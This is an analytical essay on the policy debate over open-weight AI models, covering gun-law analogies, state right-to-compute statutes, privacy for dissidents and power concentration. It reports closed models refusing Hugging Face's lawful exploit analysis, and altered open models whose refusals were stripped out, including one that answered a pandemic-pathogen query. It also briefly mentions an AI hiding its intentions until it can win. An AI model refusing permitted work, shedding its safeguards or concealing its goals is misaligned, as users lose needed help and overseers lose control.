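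In *The Second Amendment*, Lund and Winkler, two law professors with opposing views, set out what they agree on and then argue separately. Winkler describes founding-era laws that made armed citizens bring their guns to musters for inspection, and official registers of privately owned guns that sometimes involved door-to-door surveys. He considers free speech a poor comparison because the Second Amendment, unlike the First, was written with regulation in mind. Lund replies that the two rights are much alike, and that neither would mean anything if judges accepted every restriction with a reasonable purpose. Yet he also says that no individual should have a nuclear weapon. A supporter of gun rights can therefore agree that some tools are too destructive for private hands and still disagree about whether a particular model is one of them.

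Safety advocates can use the comparison to argue for restrictions. If AI is like a gun, the government could license the websites that distribute models, as it licenses gun dealers, and make them check who is downloading the most capable models. It could also require developers to submit models for inspection. Congress could ban the release of new models above a set level of hacking ability while letting people keep the models they already have, as it did with machine guns.

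Some of these rules would work badly for software. A rifle buyer gets only one rifle, but anyone who passes a check and downloads a model can share perfect copies with the whole world. Background checks would achieve little unless the government also banned sharing the files. The rule for machine guns fits better because it limits the supply of new ones. The gun rule that transfers most easily to AI is one of the strictest, so defenders of open weights would be unwise to invite the comparison.

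Opponents of restrictions who rely on the right to bear arms would risk giving up their best constitutional argument, which rests on free speech. Courts presume that a permit requirement for publishing is unconstitutional, whereas permits for guns are ordinary. In *Bruen* the Court struck down New York's licensing system for carrying handguns in public because officials had wide discretion to refuse, but it did not condemn states that give a permit to anyone who meets fixed requirements. The Ninth Circuit panel objected to the same kind of discretion in the encryption rules. A clear and prompt permit system for powerful models would be much easier to defend under gun law than under free-speech law.

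### Weapons as a check on government

The analogy can hold even if courts reject it. One of the oldest arguments for an armed citizenry is that it makes a government hesitate to oppress people. Many of the founders feared professional soldiers. When critics of the Constitution warned that the new federal government would be too strong, its supporters answered that Americans had guns and would be almost impossible to subdue.

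The Cato Institute still defends a version of this argument. *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Cavedon, Neily and Greenberg, 2026) says that the Second Amendment protects AR-15s partly because they are suited to a militia, and that the Amendment's purposes included resistance to oppression. It expressly denies that citizens need weapons capable of winning a modern war. Winkler rejects any right to revolt against a tyrannical government. He and Lund agree that almost nobody now thinks an armed populace could defeat the US military.

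With AI, the imbalance between government and citizens could be worse than with guns, and private ownership of weights will not bring them close to equality of force. A soldier can fire only one rifle at a time, so an ordinary citizen's rifle is not hopelessly inferior, but a model becomes more useful the more computers it runs on. A government with a large data centre can run thousands of copies of the best model day and night, while most citizens with downloaded weights can run one copy of a smaller model. The government can also download any open model that its citizens can, and under the June 2026 order it may get early access to closed ones.

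A more modest argument survives this objection. If people can use AI only through a few companies, a government can cut them off by putting pressure on those companies, as the shutdown of Fable showed. To take a model away from a million people who have their own copies, the government would have to search their homes or frighten enough of them into deleting the files. As with the militia, dispersal makes some abuses harder without guaranteeing that citizens would win a fight. Dispersal protects people's access to a tool, but it does little to stop a government from using its own, more powerful AI to spy on them.

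### The good guy with an AI

Supporters of gun rights often say that the answer to a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this reasoning fails for AI. He thinks that when attackers and defenders have the same model, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their software. Giving defenders a better model first would be safer, because releasing a model's weights can at most make the two sides equal.

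Mowshowitz adds that defenders used to have an advantage in talent, because most skilled people did not want to be criminals. A model that supplies the skill lets an attacker expand as far as money allows. He doubts that better tools will eventually favour defence, and says that even if they do, society has to get through the time before that happens.

He is right that computer security differs from an armed confrontation. A gun owner can respond to an attacker on the spot, or deter him by being armed. Software often needs repair before an attack, and its owner may not know about the flaw.

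The best answer to him is that open weights have not put attackers and defenders on equal terms, because open models are half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, which gives defenders a head start. His objection is therefore more persuasive against publishing a model that matches the best closed ones than against publishing one that lags behind them.

Open models also help defenders whom companies with closed models turn away, as Hugging Face found. Under a policy of arming the good guys first, someone has to decide who they are, and a company's filters or a government's list will leave out some small businesses, foreign researchers and people whom officials dislike.

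This answer has limits because a head start helps only those who use it. A hospital that has not updated its software in two years is vulnerable even to a six-month-old model. The lag could also shrink. The answer also does not address his point about talent, because an unskilled criminal gains from an open model even when a better closed one exists. The gun analogy cannot settle how much such criminals gain or whether defenders gain more, which has to be measured.

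### Gun politics as a model

Open Source Defense assumes in its political advice that gun rights are winning, which is largely true in court. Until 2008, judges gave the Second Amendment almost no legal force, and Winkler estimates that they have struck down more gun laws since *Bruen* than in all of American history before *Heller*. But eleven states and Washington, D.C., ban or restrict assault weapons, and appeals courts have repeatedly upheld such bans.

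It is less clear that the movement has won by embracing danger. In the rifle case, its lawyers mostly argued that AR-15s are ordinary. Cavedon and colleagues note that knives kill far more people than rifles do, and that features such as pistol grips simply make a gun easier to use. The challengers stressed that handguns account for many more killings. Bragg cites figures showing that rifles of all kinds were involved in 3% of reported gun murders and non-negligent manslaughters in 2024, and handguns in 53%, although assault weapons were present in about 30% of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. The effort the lawyers put into playing down danger suggests that they did not think it helped their case.

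Opponents of the encryption controls wanted the public to see encryption as a useful civilian product, not a munition, and the companies behind the July 2026 open letter presented AI in a similar way. Calling AI a weapon would abandon an approach that seems to have worked both times. It might appeal to committed gun owners, but it would probably alarm many other people and make regulation easier to justify.

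One advantage of the gun-rights movement worth copying is the number of people who own guns. Americans own an estimated 20 to 30 million AR-15s, so a ban would affect many voters directly. A reader commenting on Open Source Defense's essay argued that encryption won more because it was impossible to stop than because of any legal argument, and suggested that models people can run locally might avoid regulation in the same way. In the 1990s, however, pressure from large companies mattered more than the difficulty of stopping encryption. Even so, a ban on models that millions of people run on their own laptops would meet more opposition than a ban on models that only cloud companies can host. Many users of open-weight models still rely on cloud companies to host them.

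## State laws that declare a right to compute

Some state legislators have proposed statutes declaring a right to compute, meaning a right to own and use computing resources, including AI, for lawful purposes. They don't want to wait for judges to decide whether AI models count as speech or as arms. Montana enacted the first such statute in April 2025 and, as of December 2026, appears to be the only state with one.

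### Montana's Act

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits how state and local governments can restrict people who "privately own or make use of" computational resources for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources ranges from pocket calculators to data centres and explicitly includes software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, so it would almost certainly cover model weights. The government actions it limits include tests and permits, so the Act could apply to mandatory pre-release testing as well as licensing.

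NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from a trade association of internet businesses, describes nearly identical wording in a New Hampshire bill as strict scrutiny. That is a fair description. Under Montana's Act, a compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

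- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centres, such as noise that keeps the neighbours awake

A government can argue for interests that are not on the list, such as preventing cyberattacks. It must meet the rest of the test even for a listed interest. A city worried about noise, for example, would have to explain why it banned a data centre instead of setting a noise limit.

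The Act imposes one duty on AI users. When AI wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power station, whoever deploys it must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. They can write the policy after the system is running, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The Act sets no penalty and does not require anyone to approve the policy. The bill's title originally included "shutdown capabilities" for these facilities, but legislators replaced them with the policy, which is a much weaker safeguard.

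This duty applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define, or is a substantial factor in one. It also exempts chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content. A model downloaded under the MIT licence comes with no such terms, so an operator might have to write some to qualify.

### The argument from property

Montana's legislators based the right on the state constitution's protections of property and free expression. They found that these include "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". A free-speech argument requires showing that a model's files communicate something, and Defense Distributed lost its case over gun files because it had not shown that about them. On property grounds, someone who downloads a model to their own computer can object to state interference without having to show this.

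The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, bases its case for a right to compute mainly on property rights. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, one of its policy directors told legislators that such a right "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". Economic regulations ordinarily face only rational-basis review, and people who challenge them usually lose. Under a right to compute, the government has to show that its rule is necessary. A restriction based on uncertain evidence of a model's dangers would therefore tend to fail, even though it would tend to survive rational-basis review.

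Morabito also told the legislators that the government would have to justify new burdens before they took effect, but Montana's Act contains no procedure for that. An unjustified rule would stay in force until someone persuaded a court to block it, and the Act does not specify who may sue or what remedy they would get.

Property rights alone are a weak basis for a test as strict as Montana's. States routinely regulate how people use their cars, chemicals and land. The property argument is also weaker for someone who publishes a model than for someone who runs one at home, because published copies can affect people far beyond the owner's property. The strict test therefore comes more from the legislature's decision to adopt it than from traditional property law.

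### What the Act cannot do

The courts, not the legislature, decide what a state's constitution means. If the Montana Supreme Court agreed that the constitution contains a right to compute, later legislators could not remove it by passing an ordinary law. Until then, the right is only a statute, which legislators can repeal or override. The Act's definition of government actions includes state laws, but legislators could still restrict AI by writing that a new law applies despite the Act. The Act limits agencies and cities more firmly, because they have to obey state law.

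The Act doesn't bind Congress or federal export officials either. It disclaims any effect on federal law, which would prevail over a state statute anyway. Congress could still require a permit to publish weights, and the Commerce Department could send a Montana developer the kind of letter it sent Anthropic. This is a serious weakness for defenders of open weights, since most of the American proposals that worry them have been federal.

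### A state ban on publishing weights

Suppose a Montana agency forbids anyone in the state to publish the weights of a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test. A Bozeman start-up that wants to release such a model sues.

The start-up's first difficulty is that the Act protects owning and using computational resources but does not mention publishing them. The agency would point out that the start-up can still keep and run its model. The start-up could reply that sharing copies is an ordinary use of software, and that the Act defines computational resources to include tools for disseminating information. The start-up would have a much easier case against a ban on possessing or running the model.

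The agency might also argue that publishing the model is no longer a lawful purpose because the agency's own rule forbids it. A judge would probably reject that argument, since it would let an agency justify any restriction by citing the restriction itself.

The Act is also ambiguous where it describes restrictions on computing as something "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that all such restrictions infringe those rights, or that the test applies only to those that do. On the second reading, the start-up would first have to prove that the constitution protects publishing weights, so it would again have to argue about whether weights are speech.

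If the start-up overcame these obstacles, the agency would have to defend its rule. Preventing attacks on hospitals and power stations would very likely count as a compelling interest, but the agency would find it harder to show that the rule was necessary. Montana cannot stop developers in California or China from publishing comparable models, which Montanans could quickly download. The agency would also have to explain why it could not rely on milder measures, such as prosecuting people who break into computers or requiring notice before a release. It would probably lose unless the start-up's model was clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

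If the legislature passed the same ban and expressly overrode the Act, the start-up would have only its constitutional arguments left.

### The model bill and other states

ALEC published its model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, in August 2025, four months after Montana acted. The bill repeats Montana's test and four examples, with blanks for the state's name and constitutional provisions. It omits the duty to write a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, but a state could still impose that duty because the bill lists such policies as a compelling interest. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, hoped the template would encourage other states to "run with it", as quoted in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*.

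Bills of this kind have made limited progress so far. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1124* (2026) follows ALEC's model closely but adds the state's constitutional right to privacy as a basis, which suits someone running a model at home better than property rights do. It also separates restricting computing from infringing people's rights, which avoids the ambiguity in Montana's wording. A House committee backed it 15–0, and the full House passed it by voice vote in March 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law.

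New Hampshire legislators had earlier proposed a constitutional amendment, which would have bound future legislatures. The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR 6* (2025) provided that the right of individuals to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" would not "be infringed", a phrase that echoes the Second Amendment. The next sentence was milder, forbidding only discriminatory rates and limits that "unreasonably burden" the right. A judge would have had to decide whether the government needed a compelling reason to restrict the right or just a reasonable one. The amendment never reached voters. A committee opposed it 17–0, and the New Hampshire General Court's docket, *CACR6*, shows that the House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

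Ohio's HB 392 is still pending, but it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislative session ends this month. Its last action was a House committee's approval of an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would in one respect help open developers more than Montana's law does, because it protects the "development, deployment, or possession" of computing resources as well as their use. Releasing a model's weights might count as deploying it. But the bill binds only state agencies and local governments and expressly excludes the legislature, so an Ohio statute banning open weights would not have to pass the test. Montana's Act is written to cover state laws, though in practice legislators there could avoid it almost as easily.

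Ohio's duty for AI-controlled infrastructure is somewhat stricter than Montana's. In Ohio, an operator's policy would have to conform to a recognised standard, while Montana only requires the operator to consider one.

South Carolina's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was in a House committee in March 2026. An Idaho measure failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

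### Who benefits

Supporters want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than the tools. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, argue that fraud and theft remain illegal whatever software the criminal uses, so a state rarely needs to restrict the software. They warn that limits on open-source models could stop developers from sharing tools that researchers and entrepreneurs rely on, and that limits on computing could force people to depend on centralised cloud providers. They imagine a family needing special approval for a home AI system because officials consider it too powerful.

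Their closest real example is California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They admit that its thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers, so it would not have affected the family. They worry that once a state regulates models by computing power, it can lower the threshold later. That could happen, but it is as much a reason to watch the threshold as to forbid one. Their principle also works better for ordinary crimes than for harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would not be enough.

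The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) points out that Ohio's exception for harmful AI-generated content does not specify who must have created or spread the content. A state agency could therefore use the exception to punish developers, including open ones, for what users do with their models. Montana's exception is safer for developers because it concerns people who distribute the content knowing what it is. The Reason Foundation also wanted Ohio to narrow its exception for nuisances, fearing that hostile towns would use it against data centres.

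Critics think data centres are the main beneficiaries of these laws. They warn that the laws could mostly help large corporations by stopping states and towns from regulating AI projects, Gizmodo reports. In Montana, local officials complain that the state's Right to Compute Act severely limits the public's power to control unpopular development (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

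The record in Ohio gives the critics some support. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page lists twelve witnesses. Eight supported the bill, including the state chamber of commerce and several free-market groups. The only opponent came from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, and the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that favours such laws, says that the opposing testimony concerned data centres' water use rather than the basic idea. The list includes no digital-rights group such as EFF. The law would also protect ordinary people's laptops, but Ohio towns are more likely to object to data centres.

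The only court case found under Montana's Act is also about data centres. In October 2026 the Missoula City Council tightened its zoning rules for them (Volheim, 2026, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*). O'Neil (2026), in *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*, describes the rules as strict restrictions on what counts as a data centre and where one can go. CubCloud AI, a local company, sued the city the following month. It argues that the rules amount to a ban that violates the Right to Compute Act (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*).

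The city could defend its rules as preventing nuisances, one of the interests the Act lists, but it would still have to show that they are necessary and narrow. No ruling had been reported by early December. If the judge decides that the Act protects only people who can first prove a constitutional violation, the Act will offer little extra help to a developer who wants to publish weights. If the judge makes the city justify its rules from the start, that developer will have a useful precedent, at least against Montana's agencies and towns.

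## Privacy, dissent and the concentration of power

American constitutional rights and state laws do not protect a protest organiser in Iran. Some defenders of open weights therefore focus on risks that exist in any country. If people can use AI only through a company's servers, the company can read what they ask and cut them off. It may also be one of very few companies that control the technology.

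### Who can read a user's prompts

Alex Gladstein makes the privacy argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay for the Journal of Democracy. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, and he imagines one, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. Her questions would stay on her laptop if she used a downloaded model, but ChatGPT or Claude would send them to a company's servers, where staff could read them, spies could steal them and governments could demand them.

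The risk of a government demand varies among Gladstein's three countries. An American company has little reason to answer a request from Tehran, since sanctions already keep most American companies out of Iran. India is a large market, and a company that wants to stay there has to deal with its courts and police. Gladstein cites OpenAI's transparency reports as evidence that AI companies comply with governments to stay in business. The number of requests is a poor guide to the danger for one organiser, though, because a company's answer to a single request could put her in prison.

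HRF has trained dozens of activists to use AI, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia, Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples show that AI is useful to activists, but they are weaker evidence that activists need open weights. Gladstein concedes that running AI on one's own device is "still in the early stages" and that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the agents activists want.

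Small models are improving. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B easily the most capable model that a consumer machine can run, and rates it about level with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna. Its 27 billion weights take up about 27 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. A bigger model can be split among several old computers or phones. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (April 2026) suggested that a program called Mesh-LLM would let dissidents with a few spare devices use the most powerful models. That was too hopeful, since Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 88 laptops with 32 gigabytes each.

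A local model also protects only the prompts. Police can seize the laptop or infect it with spyware, and an agent that sends emails or posts online reveals something each time. A local model would not have hidden anyone from the system that, according to HRF, Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán secretly bought to track people through location data from their phone apps.

### Private servers

A user may be able to keep prompts private without owning the hardware. Tinfoil, a company that hosts Kimi K3, says it encrypts prompts so that only an enclave can read them. An enclave is a sealed-off part of the hardware that even Tinfoil supposedly cannot look into. PayPerQ offers similar access without an account and accepts Bitcoin, which helps people who cannot safely use a credit card. The thirteenth edition of *HRF's AI for Individual Rights newsletter* cautions that users must trust the company's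 claim, that the protection depends on the enclave's security, and that using the service isn't the same as running the model on your own device.

Enclaves do not require published weights. If Anthropic or OpenAI ran their closed models in enclaves, much of the privacy case for open release would disappear. But a developer that cannot see prompts loses one of the main safety advantages of a closed model, the ability to review suspicious conversations and ban the people behind them. It would keep some control, because automatic filters could still run inside the enclave. Open weights let users get this kind of privacy without waiting for the developer to accept that loss of control, because a small company like Tinfoil can download a leading model and host it in an enclave.

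### Repressive governments can download models too

In spring 2026 Russia's digital ministry proposed rules that could block ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which send Russian users' data abroad. Open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek could still be used, HRF reports, if they kept data in the country and ran on infrastructure that Russian state organisations and companies control. Under such rules, open weights would help the Kremlin cut Russians off from foreign AI companies without depriving the economy of AI, and it could monitor what people asked.

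Gladstein answers that authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, so activists have no choice but to use it too. This is persuasive for China, which has its own laboratories, but less so for a poorer government that would otherwise have to rent a model from a company that could refuse. Still, much of the surveillance HRF describes does not depend on open language models. A Chinese police database that reporters found unsecured held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners, combining facial recognition with passport details, phone numbers and financial records. Officials built it without needing open weights, though a language model could make such a database easier to search. The examples from Gladstein and HRF show that governments and activists both use AI, but not which of them gains more from downloadable models.

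A government can block a site like Hugging Face, although Gladstein writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from one. Bitchat, a messaging app that works offline over Bluetooth, is no longer in Apple's Chinese app store, and officials say it broke the law. But a block works less well against a model than against a chatbot, because once someone brings a copy into the country, people can share the model on memory sticks.

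### Censorship in Chinese models

The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which complicates the argument about dissent. In *Open vs. Closed*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2025) recounts that soon after DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 and early 2025, users found that its models censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. HRF warns that Kimi K3 can also reproduce Chinese government censorship and propaganda, even when used through a private host.

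Open weights offer a partial remedy. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 model to remove the censorship. Stanley doubts that anyone knows how thoroughly such fine-tuning works, and says this may depend on when the developer introduced the censorship. If the developer trained the model not to discuss a subject it had already learned about, further training may reverse that. If the developer removed the subject from the original training data, the model never learned about it, and the gap is harder to notice and fix. These reports establish that censorship exists, but they don't measure how common it is or how much of it Perplexity removed.

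The censorship matters more to someone writing about Tiananmen, who should not rely on DeepSeek, than to someone planning a march in Bangkok, who may never notice a problem. American developers can also slant their models, and Stanley mentions reports that Elon Musk's company did so. If a slanted model is closed, nobody outside the company can retrain it to correct the slant.

Another worry, which the computer scientist James Landay raises in Krywko's article, is that a Chinese model might secretly send data back to China. A file of weights can't connect to the internet by itself, and a user can switch off the network before running it. The worry is more serious for agents, because users give them access to the internet and private files.

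### Losing access

People who rely on a company's servers can lose a model through no fault of their own, as Fable's users did in June. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to companies having this power as much as he objects to governments having it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he criticises Anthropic for a decision it later reversed, but he thinks the bigger problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He argues that a developer that controls access to the best models can start to see itself as the governor of the technology.

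Safety advocates can reply that the power that lets a company cut off an innocent customer also lets it stop an attacker. A law could require companies to give customers notice and reasons for a cutoff, and to hear appeals, without making them publish weights. That would protect customers in a country with fair courts, but it would do little for people whose own government wants them cut off.

Closed models also refuse some lawful work. When Hugging Face investigated its July break-in, Claude Opus and Fable refused some of its requests. Their safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", Hugging Face wrote in a post quoted by Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

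Better safeguards could prevent some of these refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register to use their models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. Registration would suit a company like Hugging Face, but a dissident who wanted to check a colleague's phone for government spyware would have to tell a foreign company who she was and what she was doing.

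People can also lose access to AI because they can't pay for it. Gladstein points out that closed models generally require a card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people, though many chatbots have a free version. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson says he would happily pay ten times what he now pays for AI, and fears that a few closed companies could charge that much without open competitors. Those companies would still compete with one another, so a tenfold rise is far from certain. But any host can offer an open model, so open models limit prices even for customers who never download one.

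### Howard's warning about concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed licensing the development of the most advanced models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get hold of the full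 models by stealing them, training their own, or rising to the top of the companies and agencies that control them. The licensing board, which decides who may build such models, could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard would instead regulate how people use AI. He would hold them liable for the harm they do with it and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

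Howard held that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened that premise. It began in a test at OpenAI, so a rule about how the public uses AI would not have prevented it. Howard could answer that testing is a kind of use, but regulating use would then mean also regulating what laboratories do before release.

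His account of who would be left with access is also in some tension with his own cost estimate. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million and thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford it, which would leave far more than a handful of companies with powerful AI. A narrower form of his argument still holds, because none of these companies could have released their models to the public under the proposals he was criticising.

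Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes a more modest case, which doesn't depend on Howard's fear that licensing could destroy society. According to *Media Monitor*, she regards preventing a mass concentration of power, and treating AI as a public good, as the clearest argument for open models. A few companies would have too much power if they could set the terms for using a technology that everyone else needs.

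Control over AI also brings influence over opinion. Howard warned that if people get most of their information through a secret model, its owner can shape what they believe. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* adds that licensed companies would gain power in policy debates, because they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't know what the models can do.

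Supporters of licensing can answer that societies already live with concentrated control of some dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, and restrain the owners through competition law and public oversight. They can also require permits for only the few most dangerous models, leaving the public free to download the rest. How much licensing concentrates power would then depend on how the law sets the threshold for a permit. If the threshold rises as defences improve, the public gets each level of ability after a delay. If it stays fixed while models improve, more and more useful models will need a permit, and the situation will come to resemble the one Howard described.

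### Who supplies open models

Meredith Whittaker, president of the private messaging service Signal, doubts that open models spread power. In *Reframing Impact* (2026), she grants that open-source software arguably decentralised power, but accuses AI's promoters of borrowing that reputation for a technology that works differently. A programmer can run most open-source software on an ordinary computer, while a leading model needs expensive chips to train and run. Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how large companies earlier benefited from the open internet and then built closed businesses on top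 of it.

The supply of open models also depends on a small number of companies, which can change their minds about releasing weights. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than half of all downloads of open models, nearly a billion in total, according to HRF. But Alibaba had begun closing its best models in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, the newsletter AI Central reports. It reversed course in August 2026 by publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. That month it was also reportedly planning to take a share of revenue from large commercial users of its next open-weight model (TechNode, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*, 2026). In November it kept the weights of its new flagship private (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

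The company has said it will keep releasing models in "developer-friendly sizes". These matter more to a dissident whose laptop could never run the flagship, while the flagship matters more to a start-up or government that wants to avoid depending on the leading laboratories. Other companies could fill the gap. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and came from five different companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But all five were Chinese, so they could be affected by the limits that Beijing has reportedly considered.

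Companies give weights away partly because this helps them sell something else, such as subscriptions, cloud computing or chips. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* highlights figures from Mozilla's report showing that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. If releasing open models stops helping a company's other business, the company has little reason to keep funding them.

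Nvidia is the most important American sponsor of open models, and it may soon own the main site for sharing them. On 3 September 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. Huang promised that it would stay open to every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (summarised in Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). As of 4 December the purchase still needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia hopes to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

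Nvidia could favour its own products without breaking those promises, for example by promoting models that run best on its chips. It would have less power over the models themselves, because developers can post their weights elsewhere and Nvidia could not recall the copies people already have. A rival could also build a replacement download site much more easily than a chip factory.

Huang left Nvidia's top job on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Gladstein writes that in between, people in the industry feared American support for open weights might dwindle. The movement for open weights depends so heavily on one executive that it has not dispersed power very far.

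Open weights weaken a developer's control over users, but they do not reduce the power of chip and cloud companies, and neither would a permit system for models. Whittaker's criticism is therefore a better argument for breaking up or regulating those companies than for restricting weights. Public funding could reduce the dependence on corporate sponsors. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Users of such models would depend on a government's budget instead of a company's strategy, though they could keep any version they had already downloaded.

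## The safety advocates' case: misuse, recall and accountability

Safety advocates want someone other than the developer to check a powerful model before the developer publishes its weights. They argue that some models will help people do harm on a huge scale, that safeguards on published weights do not hold, and that nobody can reverse a release. If all of this is true, the decision to release may be the last good chance to prevent the harm. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, objects that this decision rests solely on the developer's judgement, without shared standards. That is slightly overstated, since the EU's AI Act already makes developers of the largest models test them, but developers do not need approval from any Western government to release a model.

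### How firm the premises are

The claim that some models will enable mass harm is a forecast, which researchers can test by measuring how much a model helps an attacker. Even some defenders of open weights expect it to come true. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but he thought one would eventually appear.

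The claim about safeguards is also empirical and has more evidence behind it. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, and CFG reports that people have since made hundreds of versions that no longer refuse requests. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. This shows that the model's refusals were gone, but not that the instructions would have worked.

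Other safeguards are just as easy to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone running a model can switch off a filter the developer published with it. Users can also strip out the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated.

A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, but calls the available methods immature overall. Someone who has the missing material can still train the model on it. The approach probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to repair software is also useful for attacking it.

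The size of the largest models also offers some protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a criminal without those resources can use a version that somebody else has altered and hosted.

Almost certainly, nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos worldwide in June 2026, but Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3.

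Even if all three claims are true, the government should check models first only if the checks would catch the dangerous ones and waiting would be worse. People who worry about AI disagree about the second condition. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the safety movement, argues for waiting. It predicts that governments will ignore a threat until the first small disaster and then overreact, so advocates should save their effort for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it can win. Criminals using open models, it argues, would give plenty of warning. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. The essay expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and expects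 the government to panic at the earlier stage.

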